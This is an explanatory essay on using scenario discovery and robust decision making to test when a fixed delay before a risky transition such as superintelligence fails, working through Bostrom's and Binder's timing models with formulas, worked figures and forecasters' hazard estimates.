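# Scenario discovery for finding where transition delay strategies fail

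## The timing problem and the method that tests it

Scenario discovery is a policy analysis technique for finding the assumptions under which a plan fails. An analyst tests the plan in a computer model under thousands of different sets of assumptions and marks the runs in which it fails. An algorithm then looks for a short rule that identifies those runs, such as "the plan fails if rainfall drops and imported water becomes more expensive". Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed the technique in the 2000s, and water agencies were among its early users.

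A transition delay strategy is a plan to hold back a dangerous technology for some years so that people can make it safer before anyone switches it on. The plan can still fail, because the other dangers that the technology might have removed continue during the delay.

### What waiting buys and what it costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) illustrates the timing problem with a patient who has advanced coronary artery disease and could have bypass surgery. The operation might kill him, but without it he faces a small risk of a fatal heart attack every day, and that risk accumulates. If he waits, a more skilful surgeon may become available, or he may die first. Besides knowing that the surgery is dangerous, he needs to know how fast it is getting safer and how that compares with the risk of waiting.

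Bostrom drew the distinction behind this case in an earlier book, *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in some condition, so the total risk grows with the time spent there. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives asteroids as an example. Unless somebody learns to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029. A step risk comes from the move into a new condition, as with the patient's operation. Toby Ord calls this a transition risk in *The Precipice* (2020). Transition risk does not grow with time, so the danger of a transition is not by itself a reason for or against postponing it. The case for delay depends on whether something would lower the risk in the meantime.

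Bostrom's transition is the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but other technologies can involve the same trade-off. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder mentions biological capabilities that might permanently reduce the danger from pathogens while briefly raising it, and geoengineering projects that could end the risk from climate change or cause a separate catastrophe. A transition can also create a lasting state risk, as nuclear weapons did, and a new technology could do the same. One could reasonably doubt the assumption in Bostrom's model that a successful launch brings the yearly hazard down to a much lower level.

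Suppose the transition carries a 10% chance of catastrophe today, and a government proposes to wait ten years. Suppose also that safety work lowers that risk continuously at 10% a year, so that after ten years it is about 3.7%. Waiting carries a background hazard, the yearly rate of catastrophe for as long as nobody has made the transition. If that hazard is 0.1%, the chance of catastrophe during the ten-year wait is about 1%, and the chance of coming safely through both the wait and the transition is 95.4%. Going at once gives a 90% chance, so waiting is safer. With a background hazard of 1%, the chance with the same delay drops to 87.2%, which is worse than going at once.

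The table extends this to six sets of assumptions. The figures are illustrative arithmetic, not anyone's estimate of the real risks.

| Background hazard per year | Transition risk falls 10% a year | Transition risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.4% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 87.2% | 82.3% |
| 2.5% | 75.0% | 70.8% |

*Chance of coming through a ten-year delay and the transition after it. Going at once gives 90%.*

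The top right cell is nearly a tie (90.05% before rounding). The ten years bring almost no benefit there, because the slow progress on safety only just offsets the extra exposure.

### Why a single best date is fragile

Given one row and one column, anyone can calculate the best date to the month, but choosing the row is hard. Binder uses 0.1% to illustrate the yearly risk of human extinction. The 2.5% is the yearly risk of one person's own death, treated as constant, and it follows from an assumption in Bostrom's paper that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, so the hazard is the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites. The largest gap in the table, a factor of 25, therefore comes from a disagreement about whose survival is at stake and has little to do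 with bad data. Binder notes that a government that fears its own destruction in a nuclear war likewise faces a higher hazard than humanity does, and should accept a riskier launch.

In Bostrom's model, an early launch is best when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. When progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and when it is very slow, a long wait reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. The longest delays are best at intermediate rates, towards the slow end. A revised estimate of progress can therefore move the best launch date in either direction, depending on the old estimate. But if the initial risk is very high and there is almost no progress, it is best never to launch.

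The best launch date in Bostrom's model also depends on values, so two people who agree on every fact in the model could still want different dates. If life after the transition is no better than life now, a pure preference for benefits that come sooner pushes the launch later, because the centuries to be gained count for less while the risk of dying soon counts almost as much as before. If life afterwards would be much better, the same preference pulls the launch earlier.

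Bostrom's model mostly gives optimal delays of less than ten years, except where the risk starts very high and progress is slow. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for holding superintelligence back until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The two are not strictly comparable, since Bostrom counts from the day a launch becomes possible. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Calculating the optimal delay more precisely would not settle this public disagreement.

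The timing problem involves what policy analysts call deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities of its inputs, or the value of the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and here all three apply, because people dispute whether a successful transition ends the hazard, what the transition risk is today, and whether future generations count.

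The options could be compared by weighting each cell of the table and adding up the results, but the ranking would depend on the weights, which people disagreed about in the first place. With equal weights, the ten-year delay scores about 83%, which is lower than going now. With all the weight on the top row, it scores 92.7% and ranks first. Averaging the top and bottom rows is also odd because they measure the survival of different things. A decision-maker does have to choose in the end, and an observer could infer a set of weights from that choice. But the case for the RAND approach is partly about the order of work, since it makes sense to find out which disagreements would change the decision before trying to resolve all of them.

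### Starting from the plan

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, use "predict-then-act" for the usual procedure, in which analysts combine the evidence into a best estimate of the future and then work out the best action given that estimate. They think it works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise the parties either argue about the projections without reaching agreement or settle on an option that fails when the future turns out differently. Their alternative, robust decision making (RDM), reverses this order. The analyst starts with a proposed plan and looks for the futures in which it succeeds or fails.

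A RAND study of terrorism insurance shows how one assumption can reverse a conclusion. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee to insurers against very large terrorist attacks, and wanted to know if the guarantee saved taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had no way to represent what a future Congress might pay uninsured owners after an attack, so they assumed it would pay nothing and concluded that the guarantee was a net cost. RAND's analysts let the payment vary from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses, varied 16 other quantities, and ran the model over thousands of combinations. The two quantities that best separated the cases where the guarantee did well from those where it did badly were the size of that payment and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. At almost any payment above zero, the two agencies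 would have reached the opposite conclusion. This is RAND's account of its own work, and Congress, which did renew the guarantee, might have done so anyway, but the assumption of zero payment was weak either way.

Bostrom also varies his inputs, but his tables give the best delay for each pair of values for initial risk and safety progress. They suit a government that knows which pair describes its world. In scenario discovery, the analyst instead fixes the delay, at ten years for example, and looks for the combinations of values in which that delay turns out badly. This is more useful to a government that must commit to a delay before it knows the values.

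The idea, called exploratory modelling, predates the algorithm. Steven Bankes, then at RAND, set it out in a 1993 article, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*. Some models combine what is known about a system into a substitute for it, which analysts use to make forecasts. Bankes argued that when too much is unknown for that, analysts can still learn from running a model over many sets of assumptions and seeing what follows from each, without claiming to know which set is true.

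The 2003 book turned this into a way of choosing policies. Lempert and colleagues wanted to use hundreds to millions of scenarios to find strategies that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many of those scenarios, rather than one that is optimal for a single scenario. They tried this on global sustainable development over the twenty-first century. None of the fixed strategies proved robust, and the search ended with an adaptive one called "Safety Valve". A fixed wait of ten years is also a fixed strategy, so the result is a mild warning against it.

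With that many runs, someone still has to work out what the failures have in common, and people struggle to see this in data with more than two or three dimensions. David Groves and Robert Lempert proposed a computer search for these common features in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (2007). Benjamin Bryant and Lempert developed it further, under the name scenario discovery, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). Lempert still uses the wider method, RDM, and applies it to the mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025).

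### The steps in order

The 2003 book divides such an analysis into four parts, abbreviated XLRM. In the timing problem, the uncertainties (X) are quantities outside the decision-maker's control, such as today's transition risk, the background hazard and the rate at which waiting lowers the transition risk. The lever (L) is the delay. The measure (M) is whatever standard separates a good result from a bad one, and the relationships (R) are the equations that connect the other three.

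1. Write down the model, and choose a delay policy to test. A delay policy is a rule for when to make the transition, in the simplest case a fixed wait of *T* years.
2. Define failure. "Worse than going at once" is one definition, and it is the one behind the table above.
3. Choose a range for each uncertain quantity and draw a large sample of futures. A future is one combination of values, so the table contains six.
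4. Run the model once for every future and label the result a success or a failure.
5. Search the labelled futures for boxes, which are regions given by lower and upper limits on some of the quantities. The usual tool is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method, which trims the space a thin slice at a time until a box rich in failures remains.
6. Check the boxes. A box may miss many of the failures, sweep in successes, or owe its shape to chance.
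7. Use the result. The decision-maker can change the policy, or tie it to signposts, observable quantities that indicate which kind of future has arrived. Then the changed policy goes back to step 1.

The seven steps in the list subdivide the four stages of RDM: structuring the decision (steps 1 and 2), generating cases (3 and 4), scenario discovery (5 and 6) and weighing the trade-offs (7). Lempert and colleagues stress that the people who must live with the decision take part throughout, beginning with setting its goals. For a decision about delay, their participation matters most at step 2, where they have to openly discuss their disagreement about whose survival counts.

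The small table already allows a crude version of step 5. The ten-year delay fails in four of the six futures, and the rule "background hazard of 1% or more" picks out exactly those four. That rule is unreliable, because six hand-picked points narrow the threshold only to somewhere between 0.1% and 1%, and all six share a transition risk of 10% today. If the risk today were 40%, going at once would give 60%. A ten-year delay with safety improving at 10% a year would give 84.4%, 77.2% and 66.4% down the three rows, which is better in every case. A useful rule has to account for several quantities varying together, so the procedure needs a large sample and an algorithm.

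### How far anyone has applied it to this problem

Analysts of AI policy have begun to recommend this family of methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report, advises decision-makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimise around, and to decide in advance what evidence would make them reassess. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) names RDM as one way for governments to choose which crisis capabilities to fund when they cannot afford them all. Both recommendations concern preparing for AI in general, and neither is a worked application of the methods.

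Some recent work is closer to the technique. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) offers a method for finding where a university's AI policy breaks, and *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses simulation to assess AI policy. Given such work, someone may already have tried exploratory modelling in AI governance. A published study that runs PRIM on a model of when to make a dangerous transition is harder to find, and there may not be one yet. Computing power is hardly the obstacle, since Bostrom's and Binder's models are each a few lines of algebra, and a laptop could run either over a million futures in seconds.

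## A model of delay and three definitions of failure

Waiting T years before attempting the transition can have three outcomes. A catastrophe may occur during the wait, the transition may go wrong when people attempt it, or people may get through both safely. The model compares waits of different lengths by the expected years of life or existence, at today's quality, that each gives people. The decision-maker chooses T but is uncertain about four other quantities: the background hazard λ, today's transition risk p0, the rate δ at which waiting lowers that risk, and V, the value of a successful transition in years. The worked figures are illustrative unless attributed to a named author.

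### The value of waiting

With a constant hazard λ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−λt). Adding up that chance over a wait of T years gives the expected number of years survived before the transition, (1 − e^(−λT))/λ. With a hazard of 1% per year, the expected number for a ten-year wait is 9.5.

People reach the transition with probability e^(−λT). By then its risk has dropped to p0·e^(−δT). If it succeeds they gain V years, and if it fails they gain nothing more. The value of waiting T years is therefore

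U(T) = (1 − e^(−λT))/λ + e^(−λT) · (1 − p0·e^(−δT)) · V

For the average person alive today, Bostrom sets λ at 2.5% and V at 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever. If the transition risk is 10% today and falls at 10% a year, this person can expect about 1,059 more years of life with a ten-year wait, 9 of them before the transition, compared with 1,260 if the transition happens immediately. The person has a 22% chance of dying during the wait.

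### When to stop waiting

Suppose the transition risk has fallen to some level p. Each further year of waiting adds one year of ordinary life. It also adds δpV years, because a safer transition is more likely to deliver V. Against this, people may die before they get there, which costs λ(1 − p)V. Waiting pays as long as 1 + δpV is greater than λ(1 − p)V, and rearranging this gives a condition on the risk:

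p > (λ − 1/V)/(λ + δ)

The right-hand side is the acceptable risk at launch. People should wait while the transition risk is above it and go once the risk has fallen that far. The best delay is the time this takes:

T* = (1/δ) · ln[p0(λ + δ)/(λ − 1/V)]

If today's risk is acceptable, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the best delay is zero. For the average person in the example, the acceptable risk is 19.4%, so a transition risk of 10% is low enough to start the transition immediately.

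The best delay is infinite when V is no greater than 1/λ. A person with a 2.5% annual hazard can expect to live 40 more years without a transition, so even a perfectly safe transition that offered only 40 years would not be worth having. If waiting adds no safety (δ = 0), the choice is between transitioning immediately and never transitioning, and transitioning immediately is better when (1 − p0)V exceeds 1/λ.

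Bostrom begins with that now-or-never comparison. If life expectancy is 1,400 years with a successful transition and 40 without one, going at once raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. Some readers took this as a claim about acceptable risk. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only how life expectancy changes under its assumptions, and that it ignores much else. The 97% threshold does depend on those assumptions. Under the timing formula, if people can wait while the risk falls at 10% a year, the highest risk worth taking drops to 19.4%.

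If the model gives a three-year wait today and analysts run it again next year for the people then alive, it gives two years, because the transition risk has fallen in the meantime while the acceptable level has stayed the same. Another reader of Bostrom suspected an infinite regress, in which each new run would give three years again. That would happen if the risk had stayed the same.

### How the two published models fit in

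U(T) is Bostrom's life-years model with different letters. He writes m0 for the death rate before the transition, which is λ here, and m1 for the death rate after it, so V = 1/m1. He also states safety progress as the fraction of risk removed in a year, so his 10% a year is a continuous rate of about 10.5%. With that conversion and a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives a best delay of 0.67 years, which matches the 8.1 months in his table. But for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, his table gives 14.3 years, while the formula gives 31.4. A reader who recoded the model found this error.

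The same formula covers two of Bostrom's extensions. A preference for earlier benefits adds the discount rate to the hazard both before and after the transition. If life afterwards is better as well as longer, V is multiplied by the improvement in quality. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, V falls from Bostrom's 1,400 years to about 65. A lifespan of a billion years would give about 67, so a decision-maker who discounts at that rate has a modest V however long people might live.

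Without discounting, V can be enormous, especially if it represents the whole future of humanity. The term 1/V then becomes negligible, and the acceptable risk is λ/(λ + δ). This is the result of Binder's 2021 model, in which the only goal is to maximise the chance of a successful transition. Bostrom summarises its rule as waiting until the proportional rate of safety improvement has dropped to the background hazard. At λ = 0.1% and δ = 10%, the acceptable risk is about 1%. A government that feared for its own survival and put its hazard at 1% a year would accept 9%. Binder noted that safety research could therefore prompt such a government to go ahead too early. If a published technique cut the transition risk from 15% to 5%, the government would proceed, although it would be better for humanity as a whole to keep waiting.

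For very large V, it is easier to drop the years and work with the probability of success,

e^(−λT) · (1 − p0·e^(−δT))

which is the chance of getting through both the wait and the transition. This is a close approximation even for quite ordinary values. The years lived during a ten-year wait can add at most ten to U(T), which is 0.7% of a V of 1,400 years.

A reader complained that the 1,400 was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion would have produced "launch immediately" for all but extreme settings. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate a point. But the number matters less than the reader thought. With a hazard of 2.5% and a risk-reduction rate of 10%, replacing 1,400 years with infinity raises the acceptable risk only from 19.4% to 20%. The choice of V matters far more when V is small.

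### Three ways for a delay to fail

Someone who knew all four uncertain quantities could calculate T* directly. Testing a fixed delay requires a rule for what counts as failure, and at least three such rules are reasonable.

Under a comparison test, the delay fails if it is worse than going at once (U(T) < U(0)). Under a regret test, it fails if it falls short of the best delay for that future by more than some tolerance. Under a target test, it fails if the probability of success is below a fixed standard.

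The same future can count as a failure under one definition but not another. Suppose V is very large, the transition risk is 10%, falling at 10% a year, and the background hazard is 0.8%. The ten-year delay succeeds with probability 88.9%, compared with 90.0% for going at once and 90.4% for the best delay, which is three years. The ten-year delay therefore fails the comparison test by about one percentage point, but it passes the regret test with a tolerance of five points because it is only 1.5 points worse than the best delay.

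The table adds three other futures, with a regret tolerance of five points and a target of 80%.

| Risk today | Hazard | Risk-reduction rate | Ten-year delay | Going at once | Best delay | Comparison test | Regret test | Target test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 10% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 90.4% (3 years) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 10% | 2.5% | 10% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% (no delay) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
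| 40% | 0.1% | 5% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 92.3% (60 years) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 40% | 2.5% | 10% | 66.4% | 60.0% | 67.3% (7 years) | Passes | Passes | Fails |

*Probability of success for very large V, and the verdict of each test on the ten-year delay.*

The comparison test suits a legislature voting yes or no on a single moratorium, because nobody needs to agree on a tolerance or a target. However, it counts a delay that loses by a hundredth of a point as a failure, just like one that loses by fifteen points. It also doesn't detect missed opportunities. In the third row, a ten-year delay passes because it is a great improvement on going at once, but it is still 17 points worse than waiting sixty years.

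The regret test is better for choosing the length of a delay, since it measures how much worse the chosen delay does than the best one available. Analysts also use regret to select policies, for instance by taking the one whose worst regret is smallest. Setting the tolerance, however, is a judgement about values. If failure means human extinction, a tolerance of five percentage points means treating an enormous risk as negligible. When V is too small to work in probabilities, the tolerance has to be in years or as a share of the best available result.

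A target is the most natural standard for a safety regulator, but the last row shows a problem with using one here. The ten-year delay misses the 80% target, and so does every other delay, since the best reaches only 67.3%. A search for failures under this test would largely find futures in which the technology is very dangerous whatever anyone does. Those futures may be worth knowing about, but they are not an argument against a ten-year delay in particular. An analyst who wants to use a target could first exclude the futures in which no delay can meet it.

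### The boundary of the comparison test

For very large V, a short derivation gives the exact line between success and failure under the comparison test. The delay fails when e^(−λT)(1 − p0·e^(−δT)) is less than 1 − p0. Taking logarithms and solving for the hazard gives

λ* = (1/T) · ln[(1 − p0·e^(−δT))/(1 − p0)]

The delay fails if the hazard is above λ* and succeeds if it is below. In the running example, with a risk of 10% falling at 10% a year, λ* is 0.68%, so a hazard of 0.8% was slightly too high.

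| Transition risk today | δ = 1% | δ = 5% | δ = 10% | Risk falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.43% | 0.68% | 1.05% |
| 20% | 0.24% | 0.94% | 1.47% | 2.23% |
| 40% | 0.62% | 2.33% | 3.52% | 5.11% |

*Highest yearly background hazard at which a ten-year delay is no worse than going at once, for very large V.*

The last column gives an upper limit that holds even if safety research removes all transition risk by the end of the wait. The delay would still fail if the chance of surviving the wait were lower than 1 − p0, which happens when λT exceeds ln[1/(1 − p0)]. For a transition risk of 10%, the limit on λT is 0.105, so the longest wait is about ten and a half years with a hazard of 1% a year and a little over four years with a hazard of 2.5%. A longer delay fails at any rate of risk reduction, because the risk during the wait is greater than the ten percentage points of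 transition risk that research could remove.

This ceiling is useful because it doesn't depend on how safety progresses. The risk cannot fall below zero, whether it falls steadily, in bursts or all at once on the last day. Two people who disagree about the prospects of safety research can still agree that certain delays are too long, provided they agree on the hazard and today's risk and agree that V is very large.

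### When the value of success matters

If V is smaller, the years that people live during the wait also matter. Suppose the transition risk is 10%, the hazard is 1%, the risk-reduction rate is 5% and the delay is ten years. The delay reduces the probability of success from 90.0% to 85.0%, a loss worth 5% of V, but it adds 9.5 years of life before the transition. Delaying is therefore better than going at once if V is less than about 190 years.

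If V is the expected time until the next catastrophe after a successful transition, the figure of 190 years corresponds to a yearly hazard of about 0.53%. So the ten-year delay counts as a failure in this future only if the transition cuts the hazard roughly in half, from 1% a year to below 0.53%. People who expect advanced technology to end most other dangers will easily accept that, but someone who expects the world to remain about as dangerous after the transition could consistently favour the delay while agreeing about everything else.

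In this example, some delay is worthwhile until V reaches 250 years, so a V above 190 years does not by itself mean that people should go at once. With a V of 200 years, the best delay is about four years, and ten is too long.

The formula also assumes that a life of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as one of 40. Bostrom doubts that most people think this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore tries a version in which each additional year counts for less, using a curve from studies of how people value length of life. This makes the decision-maker more cautious. In Bostrom's tables, with a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after the transition and progress of 10% a year, the best delay rises from 6.7 years to 8.4 if the starting risk is 50%, and from zero to just over a year if it is 20%.

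### Waiting too long and waiting too short

The comparison test has a single boundary, but the regret test usually has two, because a ten-year delay can be either too long or too short, and these mistakes occur in very different futures.

Suppose the transition risk is 40% and falls at 10% a year, with V again very large. If the hazard is 1.7%, ten years is almost exactly the best delay and the regret is close to zero. A lower hazard makes waiting less risky, so the best delay is longer, while a higher hazard shortens it. The ten-year delay passes if the hazard is between about 0.45% and 3.9%. Outside that range it is more than five points worse than the best delay, because it is too short at lower hazards and too long at higher ones.

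The second and third rows of the earlier table are a pair of this kind. The ten-year delay succeeds 75.0% of the time in both, but a government that waited ten years would regret not having started at once in one case and not having waited sixty years in the other. A report that the delay "fails when the chance of success is about 75%" would be accurate, but the government couldn't use it to decide whether to shorten or lengthen the delay.

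An analyst using the regret test should therefore record the two kinds of failure separately. Mixing them also makes simple rules harder to find, because the failing futures lie on both sides of a band of passing ones, and any single box that contains both groups must also contain much of that band.

Sometimes only one kind of failure is possible. With a transition risk of 10% falling at 10% a year, a ten-year wait leaves a risk of 3.7%. A longer wait could remove at most that 3.7%, so ten years can never be too short by more than five percentage points, though it can still be much too long.

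### What happens when the rates change

U(T) assumes that the transition risk falls at the same rate every year. Bostrom thinks this unlikely for advanced AI. Before a system exists, safety researchers have to work on its less capable predecessors. Once they can examine the system itself, they may make rapid progress at first, then slow down as they run out of easier problems. In one of his schedules, the risk falls at 70% a year for about the first three and a half months after the system becomes available, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that.

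Under this schedule, the 10% risk in the running example falls to 3.75% after ten years, compared with 3.7% at a steady rate of 10%. With a hazard of 0.8%, the ten-year delay succeeds 88.8% of the time instead of 88.9%. The comparison test gives the same result by nearly the same margin.

The ten-year delay still passes the regret test, but its regret rises from 1.5 points to 4.9, just inside the tolerance. Most of the improvement now comes in the first 1.3 years, after which the risk is down to 5.2%. The best delay is 1.3 years rather than three, and it succeeds 93.8% of the time. Someone who assumed steady progress would underestimate how close the ten-year delay is to failing.

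For very large V, the outcome of a fixed delay depends only on the total hazard accumulated during the wait and the transition risk at the end, while the outcome of going at once depends only on today's risk. So the comparison test gives the same answer for every path that shares these three values. Regret also depends on the rest of the path, because the analyst has to compare the delay with every other possible transition date. The comparison test is therefore worth running even when regret is the main interest, because its results are less sensitive to the shape of the path, which nobody knows much about.

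The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom separates the time it takes to develop a system that is ready for use from any further pause before people deploy it. He expects safety work to progress faster once the system exists, so he finds that a pause at the end is usually worth more than slower development. In one of his scenarios, development takes ten years by default and the starting risk is 50%. If the decision-maker could control both periods, the best choice would be to skip the development period and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom does not claim that anyone could do this, and he expects development time to be hard to influence. A ten-year delay in development and a ten-year delay in deploying a finished system are different policies, so an analyst should test them separately.

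The background hazard may change too. Suppose it is 0.5% a year for the first five years and 1% a year for the next five. The ten-year total is 7.5%, which is above the running example's limit of 6.8%, although a steady 0.5% would have stayed below it. Bostrom thinks the hazard is more likely to rise than fall around the time that advanced AI becomes possible, because systems just short of that level could help people make biological weapons, destabilise politics or trigger a war. New medicines would take longer to affect death rates, since they have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

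Such changes affect Bostrom's results unevenly. With the safety schedule above, a starting risk of 50% and a 3% discount rate, the best pause in his tables is 1.3 years. If the death rate dropped at the start of the pause to the level he expects after a successful transition, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a 1.5% discount rate. If the death rate doubled instead, the best pause would still be 1.3 years, but at a starting risk of 80% it would shorten from 6.3 years to 2.6.

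One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is, though he admits one could push the best date back considerably. This omission is serious for someone looking for a single best date, but it matters less in exploratory modelling, where the analyst can include futures with falling death rates.

### Pauses that backfire

In the model so far, waiting always makes the transition safer. But Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that a pause on AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm, and these affect different parts of the model.

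Some raise the transition risk. Work might continue in secret or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might shift work to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Hardware and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. Others raise the background hazard, for example if a recession makes countries more hostile to each other, or if the pause prolongs exposure to dangers that better AI could have reduced. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

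A pause that makes the transition steadily more dangerous has a negative δ. If the risk grows at 5% a year, ten years raise it from 10% to 16.5%. The chance of success is then at most 83.5%, even if nothing else is dangerous, so the delay fails the comparison test at every level of background hazard. If δ is negative and the transition is worth more than the years people would have without one, the only sensible options are to transition at once or never, because a later transition would be worse than one today.

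Milder cases are harder to see. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year as before, but hardware improvements multiply the remaining risk by 1.5 when the pause ends. With a hazard of 0.5%, this jump lowers the chance of success after ten years from 91.6% to 89.9%. That is just enough to make the delay worse than going ahead at once, even though the researchers would have reported steady progress throughout.

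A permanent pause concerns T rather than δ. Bostrom describes how it could happen without anyone deciding on it. People might say "not today" each time the launch date arrives, just as a swimmer who has resolved to go in may stand at the edge of cold water and keep putting it off. If V is very large, a permanent pause has no chance of success at any level of hazard, because the background catastrophe eventually happens. The model treats the length of the delay as the decision-maker's choice, but in practice it is also partly uncertain.

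The likelihood of these effects depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer that uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a small number of months, so this kind of pause cannot last ten years. A pause that long would need a government moratorium or an international agreement, and there he sees greater dangers of militarisation, cheating and the pause becoming permanent.

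A critic who commented on Bostrom's list argued that much of it describes pauses that never happened. If development continues underground or countries cheat, the attempt to pause has failed, but this does not show that speeding up would have been safer. The critic added that the world already controls nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global totalitarian state. The objection is partly right, because an ignored call for a pause is not a ten-year delay and should not count as evidence against one. But it does not apply to hardware growth during a successful pause on AI systems, unless the pause also covers hardware. A government can also only choose which policy to attempt and cannot guarantee the outcome, so if developers would probably evade a ban, a test of that policy should include the evasion.

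### Whose years count

Many readers criticized Bostrom's person-affecting standard. In the comments on Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit pointed out that existing people care about things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as their children's happiness or the world not ending. Another reader said the standard was close to that of someone willing to kill everyone who stands in the way of a personal goal. This reader argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

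Bostrom replied that he does not regard the standard as correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories each influence the decision. If ethics is complicated, it makes sense to work out what each part implies before combining them. He accepted that concern for children favours a later date, but noted that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait.

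This is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to act on the result, because even a small sacrifice for future generations changes the result a great deal. One reader recalculated Bostrom's best delays for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. At a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of killing everyone falls from about 19% to 6%.

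Giving up 10% of life expectancy is equivalent to a regret tolerance of 10%, so the reader had in effect found the longest delay that passes a regret test by Bostrom's own standard. Even when the best dates under the two standards are a decade apart, a delay of several years may still be tolerable under both. An analyst can check this by testing the same delay against each standard.

For that to work, λ and V must both describe an individual or both describe humanity. An individual's hazard of 2.5% goes with an individual's V of 1,400 years, and the much lower hazard of human extinction goes with the much larger value of humanity's future. Combining the 2.5% hazard with a V of a million years in one future would count one person's ordinary death as the loss of everyone who might ever live.

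## Choosing the ranges and sampling the futures

An analyst setting a range for the background hazard first has to decide whose survival it measures. The running example has a 10% transition risk, a ten-year delay and a very large V. At Bostrom's individual death rate of 2.5% a year, the delay fails the comparison test however fast safety improves. At Binder's illustrative extinction rate of 0.1% a year, it fails only if the transition risk falls by less than about 1% a year.

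It is better to sample the hazard to individuals and the hazard to humanity separately, because most values in a single range from 0.1% to 2.5% would describe neither a typical person nor humanity. Life tables give the individual hazard fairly precisely, although it varies widely with age. Bostrom puts the yearly death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08%. The hazard to humanity has to be estimated by judgement.

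### Estimates of the hazard to humanity

Forecasters usually give the chance of a catastrophe over a century or so. An analyst can spread that chance over the years to get a yearly hazard. If the transition is the arrival of advanced AI, the analyst first has to remove AI risk from the forecast. Otherwise the model counts the same risk twice, once during the wait and again at the transition.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one from AI at one in ten. He defines an existential catastrophe as extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

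In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. In May and June 2026 it ran a survey about a less extreme event, the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results.

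| Estimate | All causes | From AI | Remaining hazard per year | Break-even δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | 16.7% | 10% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Tournament, median expert, extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 0.04% | 1.4% |
| Tournament, median superforecaster, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.008% | 2.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute 2026, median expert, over 10% of people killed, by 2100, with rapid AI progress | 15% | 10% | 0.07% | 0.6% |

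*The last two columns are illustrative arithmetic, not the forecasters' own figures. The remaining hazard is the difference between the first two columns, spread over the period. The break-even δ is the slowest safety progress at which a ten-year delay is no worse than going at once, for very large V, if the risk from AI is today's transition risk.*

All four hazards are below Binder's 0.1%. The superforecasters and Ord differ by a factor of 26 on the risk from AI, but with either set of figures, a ten-year delay is better than transitioning immediately if safety work lowers the transition risk by 2.5% a year. The superforecasters think the transition is much safer than Ord does, but they also think the world without it is much safer, so the two differences partly cancel.

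The subtraction is rough, partly because the difference between two medians may not match any forecaster's own estimate. It is also unclear which catastrophes count as background and which as AI. If terrorists used existing AI to engineer a pandemic, that would belong to the background hazard because it could happen while the world waits, but a forecaster might well count it as an AI catastrophe. Some of the experts in the 2026 survey argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Counting the whole 15% as background would raise the hazard to about 0.2% a year. A range for humanity might therefore run from 0.005% to 0.2% a year, or up to 1% if it has to cover Binder's case of a government that fears its own destruction.

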